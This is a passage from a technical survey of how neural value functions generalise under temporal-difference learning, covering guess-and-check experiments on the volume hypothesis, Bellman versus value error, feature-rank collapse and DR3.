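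The initial scale can still affect which value function TD learning reaches. Suppose the network with squared weights learns from one transition with reward 2 and discount factor 0.9, where s has the features (1, 2) and s′ has the features (1, 0). TD updates have the same exponential form as before, with the TD error in place of the regression error. From very large initial weights, learning ends at V(s) ≈ 2.44 and V(s′) ≈ 0.49. From very small ones, it ends at V(s) = 2 and V(s′) = 0. Both pairs of values satisfy the Bellman equation for this transition, and the scale of the initial weights alone determines the value of s′, from which no transition was recorded.

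With more transitions, learning may not converge. Agazzi and Lu (2019), in *Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear function approximation*, revisited a known counterexample with three states, in which the value functions the learner can represent form a spiral and TD updates keep pushing the estimate outwards. They multiplied the function's output by 100 and reduced the step size to match. The weight then had to move only a short distance, over which the spiral is almost straight, and learning converged.

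In the kernel regime, TD learning provably converges when the data come from the policy under evaluation and each update averages over all of that policy's transitions. If the network has enough weights to set every state's value independently, it converges exponentially fast to the true value function. If it has fewer, it converges to a nearby solution. For basic TD learning, the error of that solution is at most about 1/(1 − γ) times that of the best linear approximation around the initial weights, or ten times for a discount factor γ of 0.9. The guarantee requires the features to stay almost fixed, so it doesn't cover feature learning.

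In the mean-field regime, by contrast, the features of a very wide network change during training. The output is an average over many hidden units instead of a larger sum, so each unit has to move substantially to change it. Agazzi and Lu proved, under technical conditions, that if TD learning converges in this regime, it converges to the true value function, but they could not prove that it converges.

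Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, proved convergence for a version of the algorithm that adds random noise of strength τ to the updates and a penalty of strength λ on large weights. With a fixed target, these additions would make the distribution of weights settle at a known rate, but in TD learning the target moves as the weights change. Learning converges exponentially to a single limit if the weights settle faster than changes in them move the target.

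Because the limit is unique, the initial weights no longer affect the final values. The penalty and the noise take over the role of choosing among solutions, and they pull the values away from the correct ones. If the network can represent the true value function, the typical error is at most

√(τD/(1 − γ)),

where D measures how far the weights needed for the true function are from the bell-shaped distribution that the penalty and noise would produce on their own. Reducing the noise alone doesn't remove this bias, because τD also contains the penalty on the required weights. One explicit condition that Settai and colleagues give for convergence requires λ to exceed a threshold, so under that condition the penalty can't be made arbitrarily small either.

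Settai and colleagues also ran finite networks on simplified versions of two Atari games, evaluating fixed policies. In Asterix, the TD error without regularisation first fell and then rose again, and regularisation largely prevented the rise. In Breakout, learning was already stable and regularisation helped less. The added noise made only a modest difference here. They did not measure whether the games met the condition in their theorem, which covers infinitely wide networks with averaged updates. The error bound is also an average over states, weighted by how often the policy visits them, so it gives little information about the value of a state that the policy rarely or never reaches.

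## Experiments that separate the optimiser from the architecture

A trained network's predictions for new inputs depend on its architecture and on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts its weights. To separate their effects, researchers have used gradient-free methods to search for weights that fit the training data, then compared the resulting networks with gradient-trained ones. If both generalise equally well, the generalisation doesn't depend on gradient descent.

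### Guess-and-check

Guess-and-check is the simplest of these methods. It draws all of a network's weights at random, keeps the network if it fits every training example, and otherwise discards it and draws again. This is hypothesis elimination applied to neural networks, except that it chooses randomly among the remaining candidates, whereas OLIVE chooses the most optimistic one.

If every surviving function were equally likely, this method would not generalise. In the grid with ten possible values per cell, one recorded walk left a million candidate value functions. Each of the ten possible values for an unvisited corner occurs in 100,000 of them, so the walk provides no information about that corner. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the general result that if all functions are equally likely beforehand, all values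 at an unseen input remain equally likely, whatever the data.

Guess-and-check can do better because it draws weights, and many weight settings can compute the same function. A function's prior mass is the probability that a random draw of the weights computes it. Consider a tiny network with one input x and two hidden units,

V(x) = a₁ max(0, b₁x) + a₂ max(0, b₂x),

where each of the four weights is −1, 0 or 1. There are 81 weight settings but only 13 different functions.

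| Function | Weight settings that compute it |
|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 29 |
| max(0, x) and its three mirror images | 10 each |
| x, −x, the absolute value of x, and its negative | 2 each |
| 2 max(0, x) and its three mirror images | 1 each |

The zero function is the most common because a hidden unit contributes nothing if either of its weights is 0. If the only training example is x = 1 with target 1, three functions fit: max(0, x), x and the absolute value of x. At x = −1 they predict 0, −1 and 1. Guess-and-check predicts 0 with probability 10/14, or 71%, because ten of the fourteen fitting weight settings compute max(0, x). A uniform choice among the three functions would give each prediction a probability of one third.

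### How much data guess-and-check needs

The prior mass p of the true function determines how many examples are enough. The true function always fits the data, and guess-and-check needs 1/p draws on average to hit it, so it effectively chooses from about 1/p candidates. If p = 2⁻²⁰, there are about a million candidates. A candidate that is wrong on more than 10% of inputs fits N random examples with probability below 0.9ᴺ, which is less than e^(−0.1N). The probability that any such candidate fits is therefore at most 2²⁰ × e^(−0.1N), which falls below 5% at about 170 examples.

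In general, an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ requires about

N = [ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)] / ε

examples. For a true function with a prior mass of 2⁻²⁰⁰, the formula gives about 1,400 examples at the same error and confidence. The number of weights matters only through its effect on p.

This calculation treats the number of draws as fixed in advance, but that number depends on the data. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) proved a bound that allows for this, which raises the two figures to about 250 and 1,500. They also calculated how much prior mass a large network gives to functions that a smaller network can compute.

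For example, a network might have 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output, with 16 possible values for each of its 1,100 weights. It computes the same function as a network with two hidden units if the 20 weights leading into two of its units and the two output weights from those units match the small network's, and the other 98 output weights are 0. This fixes 120 weights and lets the other 980 have any value, so the small network's function has a prior mass of at least 16⁻¹²⁰, or 2⁻⁴⁸⁰. The formula then gives about 3,400 examples, compared with about 30,500 if all 1,100 weights were counted.

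The guarantee weakens as the network gets wider, because every extra unit needs an output weight of 0. With 1,000 hidden units, the figure rises to about 28,000. This is an upper limit, so it doesn't show that wider networks need more data. The theorem covers classification into two categories and assumes that some small network labels every input correctly.

### The dispute over small image datasets

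Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, used guess-and-check to argue that generalisation doesn't depend much on the optimiser. Their volume hypothesis is that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy a much larger volume than those that generalise badly. If so, most methods that fit the data would generalise.

One experiment compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with guess-and-check, which draws weights at random until the network fits the training set. Both methods were used to train LeNet, a small image-recognition network with more than 10,000 weights, to distinguish two categories of images from MNIST or from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The training sets had between 2 and 32 images, and guess-and-check drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. LeNet can fit such a training set perfectly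 and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. The randomly drawn networks nevertheless did about as well as those trained by SGD, and wider networks did better.

That comparison grouped networks with similar training losses, after rescaling their weights. Chiang's slides on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this grouping, because guess-and-check mostly finds networks with higher losses. For larger training sets, the team used other gradient-free searches, including one that changes a single weight at a time. The networks these searches found also generalised about as well as those trained with SGD, but the searches don't sample weights at random, so they don't test the volume hypothesis directly.

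Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the similarity between SGD and guess-and-check to the initial weights that Chiang and colleagues gave SGD. Those weights were drawn between −1 and 1, which makes the network's outputs large. Once such a network classifies every training image correctly, its loss and gradients are tiny, so SGD practically stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks with each method on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. Guess-and-check reached an average test accuracy of 82.8%. SGD reached 83.6% with the original initial weights and 96.3% with smaller, standard ones. The scale of the weights made no difference to guess-and-check, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number doesn't change which category the network chooses.

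Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from networks that guess-and-check had found. This improved test accuracy in almost all cases, even though the networks already classified every training image correctly. SGD could still improve them because the classification loss keeps falling as the correct category's score rises further above the others. A squared-error loss is 0 once a network fits its targets exactly, so gradient descent would leave such a value network unchanged.

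Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks, using three architectures and at most 32 training images. Wider networks generalised better when trained by SGD, but width made almost no difference to the accuracy of random draws or to the probability that a draw fitted the data. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser. Extra depth reduced the accuracy of random draws, and it either reduced the accuracy of SGD-trained networks or left it about the same, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

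The measured effect of width depends partly on how one compares the networks. At a fixed loss, randomly drawn networks improved with width under the rescaling that Chiang and colleagues used, but got worse under a rescaling based on how sharply the output responds to changes in the input. Peleg and Hein avoided this problem by using the average accuracy of all networks that fit the data.

They also found that narrow networks can represent good solutions that SGD doesn't find from a few images. Their narrowest network generalised much better when trained on 400 images than on a few, even though the weights it learned from the 400 would also have fitted a smaller subset of them.

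### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, analysed guess-and-check on a simpler problem, in which a network made of a product of matrices has to recover a table of numbers from partial measurements. They proved that guess-and-check gets worse as the matrices get wider, eventually doing no better than chance, and improves as more matrices are multiplied together. Experiments with 5 by 5 tables and 15 measurements showed the same pattern.

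The effect of width follows from how products of random matrices behave. In a product of two wide random matrices, each entry is a sum of many random terms, and the entries become almost independent, so the known entries carry almost no information about the missing ones. In a product of many random matrices, one direction tends to dominate. Each entry is then approximately a row value times a column value, so a few known entries can determine the rest.

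In Woodworth and colleagues' similar table-completion task, gradient descent avoided this weakness when its initial weights were small enough for the width.

Depth helped random draws in this problem but harmed them in Peleg and Hein's image experiments. These results are compatible because depth changes which functions have high prior probability, and this helps only if the true function is one of them. Products of many matrices favour tables with a simple row-and-column structure, which the tables in this problem had.

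### Counting networks that are too rare to draw

Guess-and-check becomes impractical as the training set grows. The chance of randomly guessing every label correctly is about one in four billion for 32 images from two categories, and one in 10⁶⁰⁰ for 600 images from ten categories. Experiments with larger training sets therefore estimate the volume of weights that fit the data indirectly.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, applied a simulation method from molecular physics to classification and regression tasks to estimate how much of weight space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, typical networks generalised as well as or better than those trained by SGD. The journal version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), adds that this advantage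 was larger in narrower networks.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the size of the training set explained the conflicting results. They trained networks to recognise all ten categories of MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST clothing images, using 30, 300 or 600 images split equally among the categories. The base network had 75,958 weights, each either +1 or −1, which gave 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings. A deeper version had an additional convolutional layer, and a wider one had 128 hidden units instead of 64.

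Wang–Landau sampling estimates g(A, Q), the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. It starts with the same estimate for every pair of accuracies and repeats the following steps:

1. Flip the signs of a few weights, typically three to nine, and measure the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1.
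3. Multiply the estimate for the current pair of accuracies by a factor f, which starts at about 2.72, and count the visit.
4. Once the search has visited all pairs about equally often, reset the counts and replace f with its square root.

Each visit to a pair raises its estimate, which makes another visit less likely. This pushes the search towards rare networks, including those that fit every training image. As f approaches 1, the estimates settle at the relative number of networks for each pair.

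Pakman and colleagues ran several searches in parallel on overlapping ranges of accuracy, and the longest run took 645 hours. Among the networks that fit all the training images, the number with a given test accuracy falls steeply on either side of the most common value. A network drawn at random from this group would therefore almost certainly have a test accuracy close to that value.

They compared this peak with the test accuracy of the same kind of network trained by a gradient method adapted to binary weights, using either the full dataset or small batches for each update. Each cell below gives the test accuracy (%) for random draws, full-batch training and small-batch training, in that order.

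| Dataset and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
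| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

With 30 images, full-batch training was 21 to 30 percentage points more accurate than random draws, and small-batch training was 17 to 27 points more accurate. With 600 images, these advantages fell to 5 to 14 points for full-batch training and 7 to 12 for small-batch training. Most of the change came between 30 and 300 images. From 300 to 600, the full-batch advantage shrank in five of the six rows, but the small-batch advantage shrank in only three.

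Whether the optimiser's advantage shrinks with more data also depends on how we measure it. The percentage-point gap in accuracy can narrow just because both methods are approaching 100%, so it helps to compare their errors as a ratio. On MNIST with 30 images, a typical random base network made 1.7 times as many errors as one trained on full batches. With 600 images, it made 2.2 times as many. By this ratio, the advantage of full-batch training grew for all three networks on MNIST and shrank for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

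Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient training finds unusually good solutions when data are scarce, and that typical solutions approach its performance as the amount of data grows. This fits Peleg and Hein's results with at most 32 images, but it doesn't fully explain those of Yang and colleagues, some of whose training sets had only 40 points or 250 images. The experiments also differed in their tasks, architectures and allowed weight values. Doubling the width raised the accuracy of random draws by about 1 to 2 points in five of Pakman and colleagues' six comparisons, but Peleg and Hein found that width had almost no effect.

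*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) uses the name "volume hypothesis" for the different claim that, apart from the loss, the volumes of different regions of weight space mainly determine which networks gradient descent produces. Pakman and colleagues' version concerns only how well typical networks that fit the training data generalise, so it could be true even if gradient descent reliably found atypical ones.

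Pakman and colleagues regard simplicity bias as a more basic explanation than the volume of good solutions. Whether a solution generalises well depends on the true function, so the training data alone can't determine that volume. The prior mass of each function depends only on the architecture and the distribution of the weights.

### A theorem for randomly drawn networks

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the guarantee for random draws to regression and to deep networks with continuous weights. Their theorem concerns networks of width W and depth D with standard piecewise linear units. It draws one uniformly from all those that have weights within a fixed range and match each of n training targets to within a tolerance τ. Suppose a smaller network of width w and depth d matches the true function to within τ/2 on all possible inputs. With high probability, the drawn network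 is then off by more than τ on at most a fraction of new inputs of about

wdWD/n,

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The learner doesn't need to know the size of the smaller network.

The large network can contain the small one in many ways, as in the argument by Buzaglo and colleagues. With continuous weights, however, the exact copies have zero volume, so Madhow and Wang also count nearby weight settings whose outputs stay within the tolerance. The bound includes the small network's depth d because deep networks can amplify small changes in their weights.

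The theorem describes how the error shrinks with more data, but it gives little information about small datasets. For example, suppose a network has width 100 and depth 10, which gives it about 91,000 weights, and a network of width 5 and depth 2 matches the true function. With two inputs, inputs and weights between −1 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.1, the main term of the full bound is about 207,000/n times an unspecified constant, where n is the number of examples. If that constant were 1, the bound would exceed 100% for any dataset with fewer than about 207,000 examples.

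Madhow and Wang also allow up to m of the training targets to be wrong by a bounded amount. The bound then becomes roughly W(wD + m)d/n, so a few wrong targets do limited harm. But when rewards or transitions are random, almost every observed return differs from the expected return, so m is close to n and the bound is again above 100%.

### Other optimisers and starting points

Comparing random draws with a single gradient method doesn't show how gradient methods differ from each other. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, trained a small network on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with its pixels rearranged differently. They compared SGD, AdamW, which adjusts each weight's step size separately, and Shampoo, which accounts for how changes in different weights interact. From the same initial weights, the networks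 trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions than those trained with SGD or AdamW, and their hidden features occupied fewer dimensions. The targets in TD learning also change during training, so the choice of optimiser may have similar effects there, but Pascanu and colleagues didn't test this.

The success of random guessing also depends on where the guesses start. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made random changes to the weights of pretrained language models, kept the changes that scored best on a new task, and took a majority vote among the resulting models. With the same training compute, this mostly matched or outperformed PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods for such models, although part of the gain came from better answer formatting.

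Useful changes to the weights were much rarer in smaller models. In a separate experiment, a small network had to continue a straight line. Random changes to the untrained network's weights had almost no effect on its output, but after the network was trained on a mixture of signals, some of 1,000 random changes produced good continuations. Earlier training on related tasks can therefore greatly increase the share of nearby weights that work for a new task.

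### Small datasets and value learning

When SGD starts from standard initial weights, optimisers and random draws generally differ most in the experiments with the fewest examples. This limits what we can infer from counting the hypotheses that survive elimination, even if we weight them by prior mass. A learned dynamics model helps only if it rules out the value function that gradient training would otherwise have reached, which is often an unusual one when there is little data.

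Most of these experiments are about classification, where a network only has to choose the right category for each input, whereas a value network has to match numerical targets. The matrix problem, some of Yang and colleagues' tasks and Madhow and Wang's main theorem are closer to value estimation, but they too have fixed targets.

None of these studies tests bootstrapped value learning. To test it directly, researchers could sample value networks at random, keep those that satisfy the Bellman equation on every recorded transition, and compare them with networks trained by TD learning on the same data.

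Simplicity bias could be harmful in such a test. Peleg and Hein note that random networks can be biased towards constant predictions. In classification, a constant prediction fails once the training set contains two categories. In the two-bit problem, however, guess-and-check would accept a network that outputs 0 everywhere, because it passes the Bellman test even though its values are wrong.

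## What has been measured inside trained value networks

Large networks trained in the ordinary way can have small Bellman errors on the recorded data and still give wrong values, as the all-zero network did in the two-bit problem. Measurements of their values, features and gradients help explain this. It happens in large part because bootstrapping changes the biases that gradient descent has in supervised learning.

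### Bellman error and value error

A network's value error Δ is its estimate minus the true value. Its Bellman error ε is its estimate minus the target, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, studied how far a small Bellman error implies a small value error. If the environment and the policy are deterministic, the two errors are related by

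ε(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γΔ(s′, a′).

Value errors with the same sign in successive states partly cancel in the Bellman error. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, estimates that are 1 too high everywhere have a Bellman error of only 0.01. If each estimate is instead 1 too high or 1 too low at random, the size of the Bellman error is 0.01 or 1.99 with equal probability, so it averages 1. Estimates that are 100 too high everywhere also have a Bellman error of 1.

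Bellman error does not determine value error, even with complete data. If the average Bellman error is 1 over everything the policy visits, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. If a relevant transition is missing from the data, the Bellman error can be 0 while the value error is arbitrarily large.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters on five simulated robot tasks. They took a fully trained policy and estimated its values from data collected by the policy itself or by noisier versions of it. At noise level 0.1, for example, the robot chose a random action 10% of the time and slightly perturbed its other actions. They compared residual minimisation, which adjusts both the estimate and the target, with fitted Q-evaluation, which adjusts only the estimate and takes its targets from an earlier copy of the network.

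The table gives results for two of the tasks. Each cell contains the mean squared Bellman error, followed by the value error as a fraction of the average true value.

| Task and data | Residual minimisation | Fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, no noise | 0.96 / 0.03 | 38.96 / 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.1 | 2.02 / 0.36 | 1,375.71 / 0.13 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.5 | 0.09 / 0.50 | 144.04 / 0.25 |
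| Humanoid, no noise | 1.11 / 0.06 | 45.58 / 0.02 |
| Humanoid, noise 0.1 | 0.53 / 0.69 | 137.83 / 0.03 |
| Humanoid, noise 0.5 | 0.07 / 0.63 | 483.69 / 0.10 |

On every noisy dataset in all five tasks, fitted Q-evaluation had the larger Bellman error but the more accurate values. In the last row, its Bellman error was almost 7,000 times the other network's, but its value error was less than a sixth as large. Choosing the network with the smaller Bellman error would therefore have selected the less accurate one.

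Residual minimisation can reduce the Bellman error by changing the value of a next action that has no recorded transition, as in the linear examples with one transition. Fitted Q-evaluation can't do this, because it treats the target as fixed. Its accuracy depends on how well the network already generalises to the next state and action, so generalisation matters during training as well as afterwards.

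The Bellman error is still informative in some comparisons. Fujimoto and colleagues found a strong correlation between Bellman error and value error among networks trained by the same algorithm when the data came from the policy being evaluated. The correlation did not hold across algorithms. With a million transitions from that policy, residual minimisation had the lowest Bellman error but typically the highest value error.

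### Feature rank

A value network's output is a weighted sum of the features its last hidden layer computes. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many independent patterns these features contain. They collected the features for a batch of states and actions in a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure the strength of each pattern. The effective rank is the smallest number of patterns whose singular values make up at least 99% of the total. Four singular values of 25 each give an effective rank of 4, while 50, 49, 0.6 and 0.4 give 2.

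In networks trained on fixed datasets of Atari games, the effective rank often fell to between 20 and 100, although each network had 512 features. A dataset four times as large didn't prevent the fall. The rank also fell in simulated robot tasks and small grids. More gradient updates lowered it further, whether the data were fixed or the agent was still collecting them. An agent reuses its data by making extra updates, so the fall in rank could limit the benefit of experience replay.

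In the grids, Kumar and colleagues could compute the optimal values exactly. As the rank fell, the best weighted sum of the network's features fitted these values less well. The rank didn't collapse when they trained a network directly on the optimal values, or on recorded returns. It did collapse when they reinitialised the network before each round of fitting, so the collapse wasn't simply a lasting effect of early training. They concluded that bootstrapping combined with gradient descent caused the collapse.

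Kumar and colleagues explain the loss of rank by a bias that often helps in supervised learning. In a deep linear network, gradient descent strengthens patterns that are already strong faster than weak ones. Bootstrapping can compound this effect because the network's output becomes part of its next target. For example, if rewards and discounting are ignored and each round of fitting reproduces 99% of a strong pattern and 90% of a weak one, then after 20 rounds 82% of the strong pattern remains but only 12% of the weak one. In a real problem, rewards and transitions can restore lost patterns. But Kumar and colleagues proved, for their simplified model, that the rank falls whenever the targets are close enough to the network's previous output.

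They also proved a result for kernel regression, but it is weaker evidence that falling rank is harmful. It concerns the matrix that turns rewards into values, not the network's features, and the effective rank of that matrix can also fall during exact value iteration on a table, where nothing has gone wrong.

To keep the rank high, Kumar and colleagues penalized the difference between the squares of the largest and smallest singular values. They tested this penalty on 16 Atari games with 5% of the original data. It improved DQN, a standard deep Q-learning algorithm, on all 16 games, with a median gain of 74.5%. It improved CQL, which lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the data, on 11 games, with a median gain of 14.1%. When agents collected their own data, the penalty raised the median score by 20.6% for Rainbow, a DQN variant, but lowered it by 11.5% for DQN itself. Kumar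 and colleagues acknowledged that the penalty "only addresses a symptom".

### Why successive features become alike

A later paper revised this account. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *DR3*, measured the dot product between the features of each recorded state-action pair and those of the next pair, whose value appears in the target. They used 1% of the data from DQN agents on two Atari games and trained networks in four ways:

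- regression on the recorded returns, without bootstrapping
- bootstrapping from the next action in the record
- bootstrapping from the average value of the actions the data-collecting policy might have taken next
- Q-learning, which bootstraps from the next action with the highest estimated value.

The dot products levelled off under the first two methods but kept rising under the other two, even while the average value estimate was stable. Bootstrapping alone can't be the cause, because the second method also bootstraps. The dot products kept rising only when the targets could include next actions that had no recorded transition of their own.

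To explain this, Kumar and colleagues analysed an overparameterised network whose TD error on the data is already zero. Many weight settings satisfy this condition, and noise in the updates moves the weights among them. Training is stable only at settings where a certain function of the weights, the implicit regulariser, has no slope in the directions that leave the TD error at zero. Under the simplest assumption about the noise, this function is

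R = Σ [ ‖∇Q(s, a)‖² − γ ∇Q(s, a)·∇Q(s′, a′) ],

summed over the recorded transitions. Noise in supervised learning produces only the first term, which favours networks whose outputs change little when the weights change. Bootstrapping adds the second term, which favours similar gradients for successive pairs. For the weights of the last layer, the gradients are simply the features.

For one transition with γ = 0.9 and gradients of length 1, R is 1 if the two gradients are at right angles and 0.1 if they are identical. If the next pair's gradient points the same way but has length 10, R falls to −8. Adding a transition from the next pair to the end of the episode adds the squared length of that gradient, 100, and raises R to 92. R therefore includes a penalty on the next pair's gradient only when the data contain a transition from that pair.

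When successive features are too similar, raising an estimate also raises its target. Kumar and colleagues proved that linear TD learning fails to converge if the sum of the dot products between successive features is at least 1/γ times the sum of the recorded pairs' squared feature lengths. The earlier linear example with features (0.5, 0) and (1, 0) meets this condition, because the dot product is 0.5 and the threshold with γ = 0.9 is 0.25/0.9 ≈ 0.28. The implicit regulariser is constant for a linear value function, so it has an effect only when training changes the features.

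The exact form of the regulariser depends on the assumed noise, and the theorem applies only near a solution. Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction by starting DQN and CQL from a network that already performed well and had small dot products. Performance fell and the dot products rose, although the training loss stayed small. On the Atari game Asterix, CQL's score fell from 5,000 to about 2,000.

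DR3 counteracts the second term by adding the dot products of successive features to the training loss. In the same Asterix test, it limited the fall to about 4,300. Kumar and colleagues also applied it to CQL and to REM, which combines several value estimates, on 17 Atari games. The table gives normalised scores averaged over training.

| Data | CQL | CQL with DR3 | REM | REM with DR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
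| Random 1% | 43.7 | 56.9 | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| Random 5% | 78.1 | 105.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 |
| First 10% collected | 59.3 | 65.8 | 53.3 | 73.8 |

DR3 also produced large gains in mazes where a simulated ant-like robot has to reach a goal. In the two versions of the largest maze, CQL scored 0.3 and 0.0 without DR3 and 26.3 and 28.3 with it, after three million updates and averaged over three runs. Atari performance still declined from its peak with DR3, so training wasn't completely stable.

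The theory also suggests that a dynamics model could help by generating a transition for a next state-action pair that has none, which would add the missing penalty on that pair's gradient. The experiments with DR3 didn't test this, and a rollout that stops early would still end at a pair with no transition.

### Whether low rank causes poor performance

Feature rank and performance often fall together, but that doesn't show that one causes the other. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) found a positive correlation between them on Atari when only the learning rate of a single algorithm was varied, using small batches. The correlation disappeared when the comparison included more models and a wider range of settings. Some networks with collapsed rank performed as well as the best ones from the narrower comparison, and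 some with high rank performed badly.

The type of hidden unit explained part of the difference. Gulcehre and colleagues trained DQN on two games, Asterix and Gravitar, in 256 configurations. With ReLU units, which output 0 for negative inputs, networks above the median rank had higher normalised scores than those below it, by 0.09 on Asterix and 1.15 on Gravitar. With tanh units, which respond smoothly, the differences were 0.01 and 0.19. Changing from ReLU to tanh raised the final rank by about 67, but this increase didn't necessarily improve performance.

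A ReLU unit can end up outputting zero for every input, and it then receives no gradient. Having many of these dead units lowers the rank and makes the network less able to learn, so they could produce the correlation even if low rank itself is harmless.

A low rank also means different things at different points in training. Gulcehre and colleagues identified up to three phases in offline training with ReLU units. The rank first falls abruptly but harmlessly, sometimes to a single digit, while the network learns simple behaviour. Both rank and performance then rise as the network learns more complex behaviour. In some runs the rank later collapses again, often along with performance. Networks trained on only 5% of the Atari data never left the first phase, so their low rank reflected a failure to learn complex behaviour rather than a later collapse.

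Adding DR3 to REM raised returns while lowering the rank, which is further evidence against a simple causal link between the two. *DR3* attributes this result to REM's features, which remained numerous but were still too similar between successive state-action pairs.

More recent experiments have not settled the question. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that trains features and values as two players in a game. On a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout, the method kept the rank near its maximum throughout, while the baseline took about 40 million steps to reach a similar rank. The method outperformed the baseline most during those steps, but the paper states that this timing doesn't show that the higher rank caused the better performance.

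Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, separated falling rank from growing value estimates. They trained soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous control, on five simulated robot tasks with 2 to 16 updates per environment step. Its value networks had two layers of 2,048 units. In HalfCheetah, more than three quarters of the units in the last hidden layer became dormant (nearly inactive). Returns still rose, even with 16 updates per step, and no run diverged.

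In Walker2d and Ant, with four updates per step, some runs diverged within 80,000 steps and others didn't. Bu and colleagues tested which early measurements predicted which runs would diverge. The table gives the probability that a measurement at step 15,000 ranks a random diverging run above a random stable one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Measurement | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of the value estimates | 0.78 | 0.98 |
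| Fall in rank after learning began | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The fall in rank predicted divergence about as well as growing values did. But in 24 diverging runs measured more often, the rank departed from its usual level in only 14, typically about 500 steps after the values did. The fall in rank therefore seems more likely to accompany divergence than to start it, at least in these large networks without normalisation.

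### How far an update reaches

A value network generalises between states only if an update at one state changes the values of others. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) calls this effect interference and measures it by the dot product of the gradients at two states, which is the neural tangent kernel described earlier.

One study compared image classifiers with agents that had to identify an image they saw through a small movable window. Classifiers with less interference had a smaller gap between performance on training images and on separate test images, with a correlation above 0.9. Value-based agents with less interference tended to have a larger gap, although the overall correlation was weak. Value networks with little interference had often memorised their training data.

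On three Atari games, Bengio and colleagues updated a network on one state and measured the change in TD loss at states up to 30 steps before and after it. Networks trained by regression on returns or on a good agent's values usually improved at states within about ten steps. Under Q-learning, the improvement was more than ten times smaller and faded faster with distance. As the researchers reduced the targets' reliance on bootstrapping, the gradients of neighbouring states became more similar.

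*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* attributes this to TD learning's tendency, described earlier, to correct smooth errors last. With a discount factor of 0.9, a constant value error of 1 adds 0.1² = 0.01 per state to the squared TD error, while an error of the same size that changes sign at every step adds 1.9² = 3.61. Fitting the sharp differences first encourages features that distinguish neighbouring states.

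The paper reports that on tasks with frequent rewards, networks trained by TD learning generalised less between states than randomly initialised networks. Networks trained by policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly, generalised more. Training a new network to imitate the finished policy, without bootstrapping, improved performance on new levels of procedurally generated games.

Less interference is sometimes better, since the more local kernels described earlier made training more stable. But *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* points out that a network with no interference can't generalise at all.

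These findings do not necessarily contradict *DR3*, in which the features of successive pairs become too similar, because the experiments measured different things. Successive states can be very similar even when an update barely improves the TD loss at neighbouring states. For example, if an update raises the values of a state and its successor by the same amount and the discount factor is 0.99, the TD error between them changes by only 1% of that amount. The experiments also differed in the amount of training and the choice of next actions.

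Even at the updated state, the TD error does not reliably predict how much the value will change, because the change also depends on the kernel and on the other examples in the batch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) measured the mismatch between the TD error and the change in value divided by the step size. On Breakout, the mismatch was larger in a network with 6.7 million weights than in one with 0.4 million.

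### Early training, resets and normalisation

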